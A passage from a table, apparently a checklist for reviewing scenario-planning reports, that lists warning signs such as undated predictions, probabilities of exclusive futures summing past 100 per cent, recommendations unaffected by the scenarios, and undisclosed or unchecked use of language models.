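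| Testable claims | Predictions and warning signs have no dates or thresholds |
| Probabilities | Exclusive futures add up to more than 100 per cent, or the estimates came after the stories |
| Link to decisions | The recommendations would be the same whichever worlds the team had found |
| Use of language models | The report does not name the model, or relies on a single run or unchecked references |
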